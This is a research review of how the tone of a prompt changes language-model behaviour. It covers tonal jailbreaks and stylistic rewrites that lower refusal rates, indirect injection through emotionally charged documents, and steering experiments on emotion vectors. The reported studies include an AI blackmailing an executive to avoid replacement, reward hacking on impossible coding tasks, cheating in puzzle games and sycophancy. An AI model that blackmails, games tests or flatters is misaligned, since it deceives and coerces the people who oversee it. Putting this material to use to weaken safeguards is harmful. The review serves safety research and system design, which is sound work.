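# Tone as a way to manipulate language models: how it works, where it matters and what developers can do

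## What tone is and how knowing its effects can be misused

The tone of a message is the attitude or emotion it conveys, as distinct from what it states or asks for. Tone can change how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to a message. A model may answer a frightened or insulting version of a request differently from a plain one. Sometimes it refuses a request it would have helped with in a plain tone, and sometimes the reverse. Writing in a particular tone takes no technical skill, so the subject interests people who write prompts (the text a model receives) for a living, companies that build chatbots, and people who want a chatbot to do something its developers ruled out.

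### Tone and content

The German logician Gottlob Frege observed that replacing "dog" with "cur" in a sentence about a howling dog leaves the thought unchanged but affects the hearer's feelings differently. He called what a word adds beyond the thought "colouring". Sander explains in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (2019) that colouring covers more than feeling, since "but" differs from "and" by hinting at a contrast, with no emotion involved. Tone is the part of colouring that conveys an attitude or emotion, as "regrettably" and "fortunately" do.

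Tone is harder to separate from content in a language model than in theory. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in wordings that ranged from flattering to threatening. They argue that a human expert can ignore a threat that comes with an exam question but a model cannot, because every token (a word or piece of a word) influences the whole output. This argument is based on how the models work, and their accuracy figures show that the size of the influence differs a great deal from one model to the next.

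Tonal priming means setting the tone of a model's input to shift its later output. The word "priming" comes from psycholinguistics. In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), a model sees a complete sentence, the prime, and then finishes a second one. The experiment tests whether the model reuses the prime's grammar ("gave the book to Mary" or "gave Mary the book"). In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, Bardol (2025) found that GPT-4 mostly did not copy a negative tone. It gave negative answers to only about 14% of negative prompts, and neutral or positive answers to the rest. He reads this as a rebound. But neutral and positive prompts drew negative answers about as often, 10 to 16% of the time, so much of the rebound may just be GPT-4's usual manner. Either way, a tone can shift a model's behaviour without the model copying it.

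### What tone is not

Restating a message in flat language shows what it contains besides tone. If a reason for complying remains, the message contained a persuasive argument, and experiments in which researchers give models such reasons measure persuasion even when the wording is also warm or urgent. If a statement such as "I am a nurse" remains, the message contained a claim about who is asking, which is relevant if true and misleading if false. If an instruction to be somebody remains, the message used role-play. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) explicitly distinguishes role-play from style. Attacks through a persona usually need several exchanges or an open assignment of a role, whereas style is a surface feature of a single message. Text formatting, such as bullet points, line breaks or odd spacing, changes how a message looks and conveys no attitude, though putting a whole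 sentence in capitals does both.

Threats fail the check because a threat still states a consequence when it is reworded in a flat tone. Panda and Rai count "threatening" among their eleven styles, and Dobariya and Kumar threaten the model with destruction if it answers wrongly. Results for threats therefore mix tone with an incentive, so they are weaker evidence about tone than results for fear or politeness.

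A harmless question about leftovers shows where the boundary runs.

| Wording | Words that carry only tone | Words that add information |
|---|---|---|
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | none | none |
| I'm so nervous about this. How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | "I'm so nervous about this" | none |
| You're brilliant at these things. How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | "You're brilliant at these things" | none |
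| I'm terrified, my son ate week-old rice and now he's being sick. How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | "I'm terrified" | "my son ate week-old rice and now he's being sick" |

The last version has a different right answer, because a good reply deals with the sick child before storage times. A model that changes its reply here is responding to facts. An experimenter who used this wording to represent fear would mistake what is mostly an effect of the emergency for an effect of tone. Even "I'm so nervous" is, strictly, information about the writer, and a considerate reply might acknowledge it, but it counts as tone because it doesn't change the facts about the rice.

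Researchers have turned this boundary into rules for writing test material. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write one-sentence emotional openings, which were required to leave the question's numbers, entities, scope, difficulty and facts unchanged. They compared each result with the bare question, so the emotional version also had an extra sentence. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving every request two similarly constructed openings, one calm and one distressed. The distressed versions scored 2.73 points higher on a five-point scale, averaged across one human evaluator and GPT-4o. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, the raters found no opening that changed the request's purpose or harmfulness. *EmoRSS* has the stronger design, although it used only one human evaluator.

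### How a chat model learns to answer and to refuse

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the usual stages of training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers, written as an ideal assistant would answer. After that, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. Panda and Rai suggest, though they did not test this, that tone can influence a model because of a gap between these stages. Everyday text teaches the model to respond to politeness or vulnerability with cooperation, while safety training concentrates on harmful requests in neutral wording.

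In a product, the developer usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. The same input may also include documents and web pages. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel, which NIST identifies as a weakness that underlies many attacks. The tone of any part can therefore affect how the model treats every other part.

A refusal is a response that withholds the help the user asked for. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow developers' and users' instructions unless a request falls into specific categories that require refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as is safe. Models sometimes declare a refusal and then supply the material, or promise help and deliver none. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and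 colleagues (2026) therefore classify each reply by whether it delivers all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none, regardless of what the model announces. Across 200 harmful prompts and 16 models, they found full compliance in 17% of cases and partial compliance in 4%.

### Counting refusals and harmful help

Two rates do most of the work in this field. For a set of test requests,

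harmful compliance rate = harmful requests that receive real help ÷ all harmful requests

benign refusal rate = harmless requests that receive no real answer ÷ all harmless requests

Many papers call the first rate the attack success rate. Both rates should be low, but a model can score perfectly on one while doing badly on the other. For example, a model that refuses everything never helps with harm, but it also refuses every harmless request. Differences between rates are given in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 3% is one point. The same rise sounds far more alarming as a relative increase of 50%.

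The definitions are simple, but studies differ in how they apply them to thousands of replies, because the judge is normally another language model. Li and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those agreed by two human coders, and the labels matched on 95 of 100 replies. Panda and Rai checked GPT-4.1 against two human raters on 400 replies. It missed an unsafe reply in 6% of cases, typically where the reply was rhetorical or subtly persuasive, which is a problem for a study of style. Their judge also sorts replies into "ethical" and "unethical", which is a looser standard than whether they give real help, because a reply can be nasty but useless.

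A model can also fail people in distress by replying warmly without answering their request. Miao and colleagues rewrote their distressed requests so that the emotion was part of the sentence instead of coming before it, and gave 124 harmless ones to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The benign refusal rate was 7.26%, or nine replies. Yet when they sorted the same replies by type, 34 acknowledged the distress without addressing the request and 7 refused outright, leaving 41 requests, a third of the total, unanswered. Their definition of benign refusal ought to include all 41, so the headline rate understates how often the model gave no answer, the failure that matters most to someone in distress.

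Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Panda and Rai's success rates for natural-sounding stylistic rewrites average 36% across their sixteen models, but no single style exceeds 14% in their breakdown by style. The higher figure probably counts a request as a success if any of the eleven styles worked. If so, it is a fair estimate for a persistent attacker, who can try again, but a poor one for a single frightened message. Comparing it with the rate for a single plain request also gives the rewrites ten extra chances to succeed.

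### One finding, several users

Findings about tone are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, and they have at least four kinds of user. Prompt writers want better answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to pick an emotional opening for each question, and it improved accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion did. Designers of crisis lines and medical chatbots need to know whether expressing distress makes a model less likely to answer. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, a model explained how to construct a fictional story resembling a deception when the writer claimed to be calm, but refused and recommended a mental health professional when the writer claimed to be distressed. Safety testers look for tones that weaken refusals so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Manipulators can use the testers' results to choose which tones to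 try.

Repairs can also do harm. Miao and colleagues reduced needless refusals by adjusting the model's internal activity away from refusal, but stronger adjustments made the model comply with more harmful requests. Researchers disagree about how much detail such work should publish. Secrecy offers limited protection because manipulation through tone uses ordinary speech. Filtering is also difficult, since a filter that treated fear as a sign of attack would mainly affect people who are actually afraid.

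### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. For tone, the potential attackers include developers as well as users. Users choose the wording of their messages, but developers have at least as much control, because a system prompt can set a mood for the whole conversation or describe the user's mood to the model. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) covers two ways a model might learn of a user's emotional state: a description in the system prompt and a disclosure by the user earlier in the conversation. Either can affect the reply to a later message, even one with a neutral tone. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this commitment does not cover other companies that build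 on its models.

The third candidate is the author of a document, email or web page that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Security researchers call an attack through such material indirect prompt injection, and it normally relies on planted instructions. An alarmed or flattering document might influence a model without containing any instructions, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would miss it.

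These people have different aims, and only some involve dangerous information. A user may want harmful help, which NIST classes as enabling misuse. A developer who wants customers to feel good, or a seller whose product page the model is summarising, may want an answer that is wrong or merely agreeable. Agreement at the expense of truth is called sycophancy. If the model is an agent, which acts through tools such as email, files or code, someone may want it to take an unsafe action. NIST would class both the wrong or agreeable answer and the unsafe action as integrity violations. Someone may also want to stop the model from helping another person, which is an attack on availability. Given Miao and colleagues' results, a distressing passage in a shared document could conceivably stop a model from helping the person who opened it, but they tested only distress in the user's own message.

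Manipulating a model through tone requires little access. Of the capabilities NIST lists, a user needs only query access (the ability to send messages), and a document's author needs only control of something the model will read. Neither needs to know how the model works internally. Adjusting a model's internal activity, as Miao and colleagues did, requires having the model itself, and an attacker who has it can often remove its refusals by further training. Manipulation through tone is therefore mainly a concern for models that outsiders can reach only through text.

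## How tone changes what happens inside a model

A model receives a message's tone only as text. It splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called the token's activation. Dozens of layers revise these numbers one after another, using information from earlier tokens, and the last layer converts the numbers at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. Tone can therefore change a reply only by changing activations. Researchers can measure that change, and when they have the model itself, they can also produce a similar change artificially and see how the replies differ.

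### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of these changes comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotion vectors. An emotion vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to one emotion concept, such as fear.

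For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt that emotion. The model couldn't use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, skipping the opening, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. To get a vector for fear, they averaged over all the stories about fear and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes affected the readings for reasons unrelated to emotion.

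The more closely the model's activation on a new piece of text points in the direction of the resulting fear vector, the higher the reading for fear. These readings respond to facts as well as tone. In one test, a cheerful user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and left the rest of the message, including its upbeat tone, unchanged, the reading for "terrified" rose, most sharply just before the reply. Most of the study's test messages describe emotional situations, such as an eviction or a dead dog, so they show how the model responds to emotional content in general, of which tone is only a part.

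Between the user's message and the reply, a chat model replaces much of the user's emotion with one that suits an assistant. The label "Assistant:" follows the user's message, and its colon is the last token the model processes before it starts its reply. For eight test messages, Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings at the colon with readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. Readings at the end of the user's message predicted the reply less well, at 0.59. The reading for "loving" rose at the colon in all eight cases, including one in which the user complained about a useless answer. Eight messages is a small sample, but the result fits Bardol's finding that GPT-4 seldom answered a negative prompt negatively.

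It can do so because it represents the two speakers' emotions separately. The researchers generated dialogues in which they set each speaker's emotion independently, then extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so a high reading on one implies almost nothing about the other. The same vectors worked when generic characters replaced the human and the assistant, so the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, whoever they are. It may do this because predicting a speaker's next words requires information about both their own mood and how they react to the other speaker's. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion seemed to capture some of that reaction.

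For tonal priming, this means that a user's fear affects the model's reply through what the model has learned about how assistants respond to frightened people, rather than simply making the model write like a frightened assistant.

### Steering towards desperation and calm

Researchers use steering to test whether an emotion vector causes a certain kind of reply, because a high reading before the reply doesn't show that it does. They add the vector to the model's activations while it runs and compare its behaviour with and without the addition. Sofroniew and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of the typical size of an activation, so 0.05 means adding a vector 5% of that size. A negative strength subtracts the vector.

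The researchers tried this in two situations where a model might misbehave. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such scenarios as tests so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. In the coding test, the model must write programs that pass tests no honest solution can pass. It can admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking.

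| Behaviour and steering strength | Unsteered | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario (0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, one coding task (0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, seven coding tasks (0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

These small additions have large effects. The paper describes a fourteen-fold increase for seven tasks, but that compares adding desperation with subtracting it. Adding desperation to an unsteered model would have a smaller effect.

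Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not explain the pattern. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a point, but with stronger steering the model emailed the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. The text did not always reveal the steering. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated, but when they added "desperate", it could cheat in methodical, composed prose.

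Steering a model towards calm can make it less likely to cheat but more sycophantic. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree more readily with implausible claims, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, the user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, the model encouraged the user to see the paintings as a gift.

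The effects of steering can also outlast it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had open models (ones that anyone can download) describe two "zones" with meaningless names. They fed the descriptions back in, steering towards a pleasant or unpleasant state only while the model processed the passages about one zone. With steering off, they asked the model to choose a zone. In five of the seven models, the more pleasant the steering, the more the model favoured that zone, even though the text was the same in every condition. Information about the steering remained in the cache, where a model stores its calculations about earlier tokens for reuse. In principle, an emotional opening could influence a conversation in the same way long after the tone has returned to normal. But Berg and Kaiser changed the models' internal states directly, so their experiment doesn't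 show that wording leaves such a trace.

### The valence and arousal axes

Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror is higher in arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues found both scales in Claude without building them in. The pattern that accounted for most of the variation among their emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next one correlated with arousal at 0.66.

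Emotion vectors are evidently not unique to Claude, though in other models the results for valence have replicated better than those for arousal. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in two small open models and found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, the correlations reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by one of the models, but only about 0.2 with stories written by the other. They did not test steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changes the output of models with as few as 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

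Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, connected these axes to refusals. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen3, all open models and far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Instead of stories, they used a public collection of texts that human readers had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Their vector for an emotion *e* at layer ℓ is a difference between two averages:

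$$v_e^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{x \in D_e} h^{(\ell)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{neutral}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{neutral}}} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Here *D_e* is the set of texts labelled with the emotion, |*D_e*| is the number of those texts, and *h*(*x*) is the activation at the last token of text *x*. For example, the vector for anger is the average activation on angry texts minus the average on neutral ones.

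The next step was to find one direction for valence and one for arousal among these 27 vectors. The researchers had the model rate each emotion word on both scales from −1 to +1. They subtracted the average emotion vector from each of the 27, then used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors differs most. This gave every emotion a short list of coordinates. A regression then found the weights β that best turned the coordinates into the ratings:

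$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \lVert Z\beta - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The table of coordinates is *Z* and the ratings are *y*. The second term limits overfitting by penalising large weights, which makes this a "ridge" regression. The weights define the valence axis. A second regression gives the arousal axis, which the researchers adjusted to be at right angles to the valence axis.

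In Llama, positions along the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but high correlations are easy to reach with only 27 emotions to fit. A harder check against human ratings of 44,728 English words gave correlations of 0.71 for valence and just 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that single words carry little information about arousal, and a separate rating program did score the model's writing as more intense when it was steered along the arousal axis. Even so, the arousal axis is less securely identified than the valence axis, though it produced the paper's most striking results.

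On HarmBench, steering Llama towards higher arousal reduced the refusal rate from 87% to 5%. On OKTest, a set of safe questions, steering towards lower arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86%. Steering in random directions changed almost nothing. Valence also affected refusals, but less consistently across question sets.

Both headline figures come from the strongest steering, 0.45 on the paper's scale, where between 29% and 71% of the replies under arousal steering were degraded text. A garbled reply is neither a refusal nor help, so a 5% refusal rate does not imply a 95% harmful compliance rate. At strengths up to 0.20, less than 2% of the text was degraded, but the effects were modest. At 0.10, for example, refusals on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 82.5%. The cleanest large effect was in the bigger Qwen3 model, whose refusal rate ranged from 95.5% at the lowest arousal to 67% at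 the highest, with hardly any degraded text. This took about seven times the steering strength used on Llama.

Steering arousal also changed how often Llama agreed with the user. On a set of political questions in which the user states an opinion, its answers matched the user's view 78% of the time without steering, 84% with moderately higher arousal and 61% with lower. In the Claude results, by contrast, adding "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The studies used different models and different tests, with Llama answering multiple-choice questions and Claude responding to someone's delusion. A rule such as "excited models agree more" doesn't hold across both studies.

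### Refusal words and compliance words

Sun and colleagues also propose an explanation for why emotion should affect refusals, which they call lexical mediation. Refusals and helpful replies tend to begin with different words. In Llama, "I can't" appeared in 77% of refusals and in no helpful reply, while "Here" appeared in 19% of helpful replies. According to their account, the model associates refusal words with lower valence and arousal than the words that open helpful replies, so pushing it towards higher values makes refusal words less likely. Once a reply has begun with "Here" instead of "I can't", it tends to continue helpfully.

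The first words change as predicted. Without steering, refusal words had 89.6% of the first-token probability on HarmBench requests. Raising arousal by 0.30 cut their share to 65.4% and lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%.

To test whether the words themselves affect refusals, the researchers froze the scores of 21 telltale tokens at their values from the start of the reply, so the model could not update them as it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. However, the random tokens may be too weak a control. At the start of a refusal, the word "I" has a very high score, and holding it there for every later token could garble the reply, which a classifier might then not count as a refusal. Random tokens usually have low scores at that point, so freezing them would disturb the reply little. A fairer control would freeze words that often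 begin replies but have nothing to do with refusing.

Another difficulty is that arousal controlled refusals more reliably than valence, even though refusal and compliance words differ more in valence (0.023 on average) than in arousal (only about 0.007). The paper also reports an angle between the two groups of words that would mean they differ mainly in arousal, which conflicts with its own averages. The direction that earlier researchers identified as controlling refusal lies 86.5 degrees from the valence-arousal plane, almost at a right angle to it. Emotion is at most a secondary route to refusal, and Sun and colleagues present lexical mediation as one mechanism among several.

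Their results for individual emotions complicate matters further. Adding the vector for excitement or joy made Llama refuse more, although the model rates both as very pleasant and highly aroused, which should have made it refuse less. Adding anger, fear, disgust or sadness also made it refuse more. The way the vectors were built may explain this. Each emotion vector includes the difference between emotional and neutral text, but the researchers subtracted the average emotion vector before fitting the axes, which removes most of what all emotions share. If emotional text of any kind pushes Llama towards refusal, that effect would appear in the individual vectors but not in the arousal axis. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would matter a good deal for tone, because excited writing adds emotion as well as arousal.

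### From steering to ordinary wording

Emotional wording changes a model's activations, which partly supports the inference from steering experiments that a desperate or excited message will have the same effect as the desperate or arousal vector. *TEMPER* (2026) compared problems in emotional wording with versions with the emotion removed and with plain paraphrases. In all four model architectures, the emotional wording moved activations three to four times as far from the original as the neutralised text did, and paraphrases moved them even less. A simple classifier could identify the emotional versions from their activations almost perfectly.

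The direction of the change gives the inference less support. Sun and colleagues placed 15 negative statements before requests, such as that the model's friend had died or that its career was ruined. All 15 shifted activations towards lower valence and lower arousal, and the one with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. This is consistent with lexical mediation, but the statements describe misfortunes, so they mix tone with content. The experiment also included no wording that raised arousal, the change that weakened refusals under steering, so it didn't test whether prompting could produce the 5% refusal rate seen on HarmBench.

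Miao and colleagues also measured how far distressed openings moved two models along a refusal direction, using the ordinary variation between requests as the unit. Harmless requests moved towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen3 8B, while harmful requests hardly moved. Steering by a full standard deviation along that direction, about five times as far, left Qwen3's refusals of harmless requests unchanged, although distressed wording had raised them considerably. Reversing the shift across a wider set of refusal-related features removed only about a quarter of the extra refusals. So wording changes many things at once, unlike steering along a single direction, and most of its effect on Qwen3 came from something other than the features the researchers had identified.

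A larger internal change does not necessarily produce a larger change in behaviour. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small Qwen model impossible coding tasks and followed up with messages in eight tones. Urgency changed the model's activations most but led to shortcut language in only 15% of runs, while the "pressure" message changed them least and led to shortcut language in 55%. The pressure message also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so its effect probably came more from that permission than from its tone. Usman measured activations at the end of the model's replies, so they partly reflect what the model had already written. When he steered with the pressure vector, a 2-billion-parameter model became more likely to choose a shortcut and the 0.8-billion-parameter model became less likely, but this test had only four questions.

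*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest check on the Claude results. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on puzzle games with planted opportunities to cheat, so that a program could detect every instance. The instructions either just told the model to win, promised reward and punishment, or said that it would be replaced if it failed. Cheating differed only marginally between these versions, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater stress. If steering predicted the effect of wording, the threat of replacement should have produced far more cheating. Each combination of model, game and wording had only ten runs, and threats carry an incentive as well as a tone, but an effect close to the size of the steering results would have been hard to miss.

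The gap may exist partly because steering changes the assistant's side of the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues used vectors that mostly represent the current speaker's emotion, and steered with them throughout the blackmail test, including while the model was reasoning about what to do. Desperate wording from a user is evidence about someone else's emotion, which the model represents separately. Instructions that threaten the model are more like the steering experiments, but the model may treat them as a description of a test or as more text from somebody under stress.

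Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers a different interpretation, in which the vectors track situations that people tend to describe in emotional language. The "desperate" vector, for example, would represent something like an agent running out of options. She draws on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, steering towards pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards unpleasant ones reduced them, yet activity on the "desperate" vector rose before reward hacking. Peiris argues that these results look inconsistent if emotions cause the misbehaviour, but make sense if each vector reflects a different situation. She proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which the model concealed its actions. If they stay flat while features related to concealment are active, the emotional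 interpretation does not explain that behaviour.

The question is open, and answering it would help predict the effects of tone. If Peiris is right, alarmed wording should have little effect unless the facts are alarming too. Roth and colleagues found that cheating rose steadily as the games became harder but barely changed when the instructions were stressful. This only partly fits her view, because their harshest instructions also described a desperate situation, which should have increased cheating on either account.

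### Where the sensitivity comes from

The usual explanation for tone's effects is that models learn from human text to link social cues to responses, preference training rewards warmth, and safety training uses mostly neutral wording. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

The best-supported claim is that models learn to represent emotions from human text. A model that represents emotions can more easily predict what an angry customer or a grieving character will write next. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished Claude model with its base model, which had only been pre-trained, taking readings just before the reply. The two models' emotion readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, so much of the structure was there before the model was trained as an assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their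 function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the finished model to a method actor. Developers cannot specify the assistant's behaviour in every situation, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from human behaviour. It is still conjecture that models help people who plead because people in the training text did so. Testing this would mean training a model on text with those exchanges altered, which the Anthropic study did not attempt.

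*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies the claim that preference training rewards warmth. It examined three datasets in which people compared pairs of answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on such data can make a model more likely to agree in some situations without teaching it to flatter users in general.

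Experiments that train models directly for warmth also disagree about how much it harms reliability. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warm models made more errors, particularly when the user had stated a belief. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) added a control by training models on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. Much of the decline appeared in these models too, which suggests that a good part of it came from the unfamiliar training data. However, reinforcement learning aimed at empathy did weaken factual recall, so training for warmth can still do some harm.

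Preference training rewards whatever its designers and raters prefer, which for some companies now includes resisting flattery. In Claude, post-training raised the readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The base model responded to extravagant praise by saying it was flattered, while the finished model disagreed with the praise and said it was uncomfortable.

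Some evidence suggests that preference training connects emotion to choices. Berg and Kaiser repeated their zone experiment on successive versions of one open model, OLMo-2-32B. Hidden valence had almost no influence on the base model's choices and little after the model had learned from example answers. The influence emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This result comes from a single model, and choosing between meaningless labels is very different from deciding whether to refuse. Moreover, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's base model already had preferences among activities much like those of the finished model, except on harmful tasks. Perhaps pre-training supplies the associations between emotions and activities, and preference training makes a hidden emotional state influence later decisions.

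A gap in safety training is the least tested explanation. Panda and Rai, who suggested it, did not examine any company's training data. Miao and colleagues observe that research on needless refusals has mostly used emotionally neutral requests, but this is weak evidence of how companies train their models. A gap in safety training would also not explain the direction of the effect. It could make a model too willing to help with an emotional request, but the models in Miao and colleagues' experiments refused harmless requests more often when the requests expressed distress. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same harmful and harmless requests, one with only neutral wording and the other with varied tones, and compare how much tone changes their refusals.

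## Effects on accuracy, agreement and false content

To test whether tone makes a model's answers better or worse, researchers have mostly used exam questions, because a program can mark them. The effects are usually small, and studies often contradict each other. Larger effects appear in a few cheap models and in models trained to sound warm.

### Early experiments with emotion and politeness

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that emotional wording improves answers. Its method, EmotionPrompt, adds emotional sentences to ordinary instructions. The researchers wrote 11 such sentences, including one that tells the model the task is very important to the writer's career, and tested them on six models. They reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from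 the BIG-Bench collection.

The average gains are much smaller. On the simpler tasks, accuracy was 51.65% with plain instructions and 51.98% averaged over the 11 sentences. It reached 55.24% only with the best sentence for each task, and the 8% figure seems to reflect that choice. Picking the highest of 11 scores raises the result even if the sentences have no effect, because some will score well by chance. On BIG-Bench, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means expert performance, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61, or to 11.92 with the best sentences. Even the larger increase is 17%, not 115%, although relative gains can be enormous when a model starts near zero, as Llama 2 did at 0.06. Some of the sentences also add more than tone, such as what is at stake (in the one about a career) or a request that the model check its work.

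*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions at eight levels of politeness, ranked by native speakers, in English, Chinese and Japanese. On 5,700 English exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest instructions and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to choose an answer at all. GPT-4 did slightly better with the rudest instructions than with the politest. Its best and worst scores, 79.1% and 73.9%, came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, which suggests that the exact wording mattered more than its politeness.

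The pattern also varied by language. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) similarly found that the effects of politeness depend on both the language and the model, based on 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies in three languages.

### Exam questions in seven tones

The claim that rudeness helps comes largely from a 2025 pilot by Dobariya and Kumar. GPT-4o answered 50 multiple-choice questions with 84.8% accuracy when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. When they ran the 50 questions again in February 2026, the gap shrank to 0.4 points, with 82.6% accuracy for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones.

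Their larger 2026 study used 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard exam-style test. Each question came in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, and the models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) repeated the exercise but told the models to show their reasoning. It also used new openings of similar length, including one for the neutral tone, which previously had none.

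| Model | Letter only: best tone | Letter only: worst tone | Spread (points) | With reasoning: best tone | With reasoning: worst tone | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | neutral, 81.3% | threatening, 79.3% | 2.1 | rude, 89.0% | neutral, 87.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | neutral, 82.4% | threatening, 71.2% | 11.1 | very rude, 87.0% | polite, 86.2% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | threatening, 90.7% | neutral, 89.4% | 1.3 | neutral, 90.1% | rude, 87.7% | 2.5 |
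| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | polite, 73.0% | flattering, 60.5% | 12.5 | neutral, 88.2% | rude, 85.3% | 3.0 |

The two cheapest models had by far the largest spreads when they could answer only with a letter. With reasoning, those spreads shrank to three points or less.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the pilot's rude wording on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions from six subjects. Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in only five, the reverse of the pilot's result. All but three differences were under two points.

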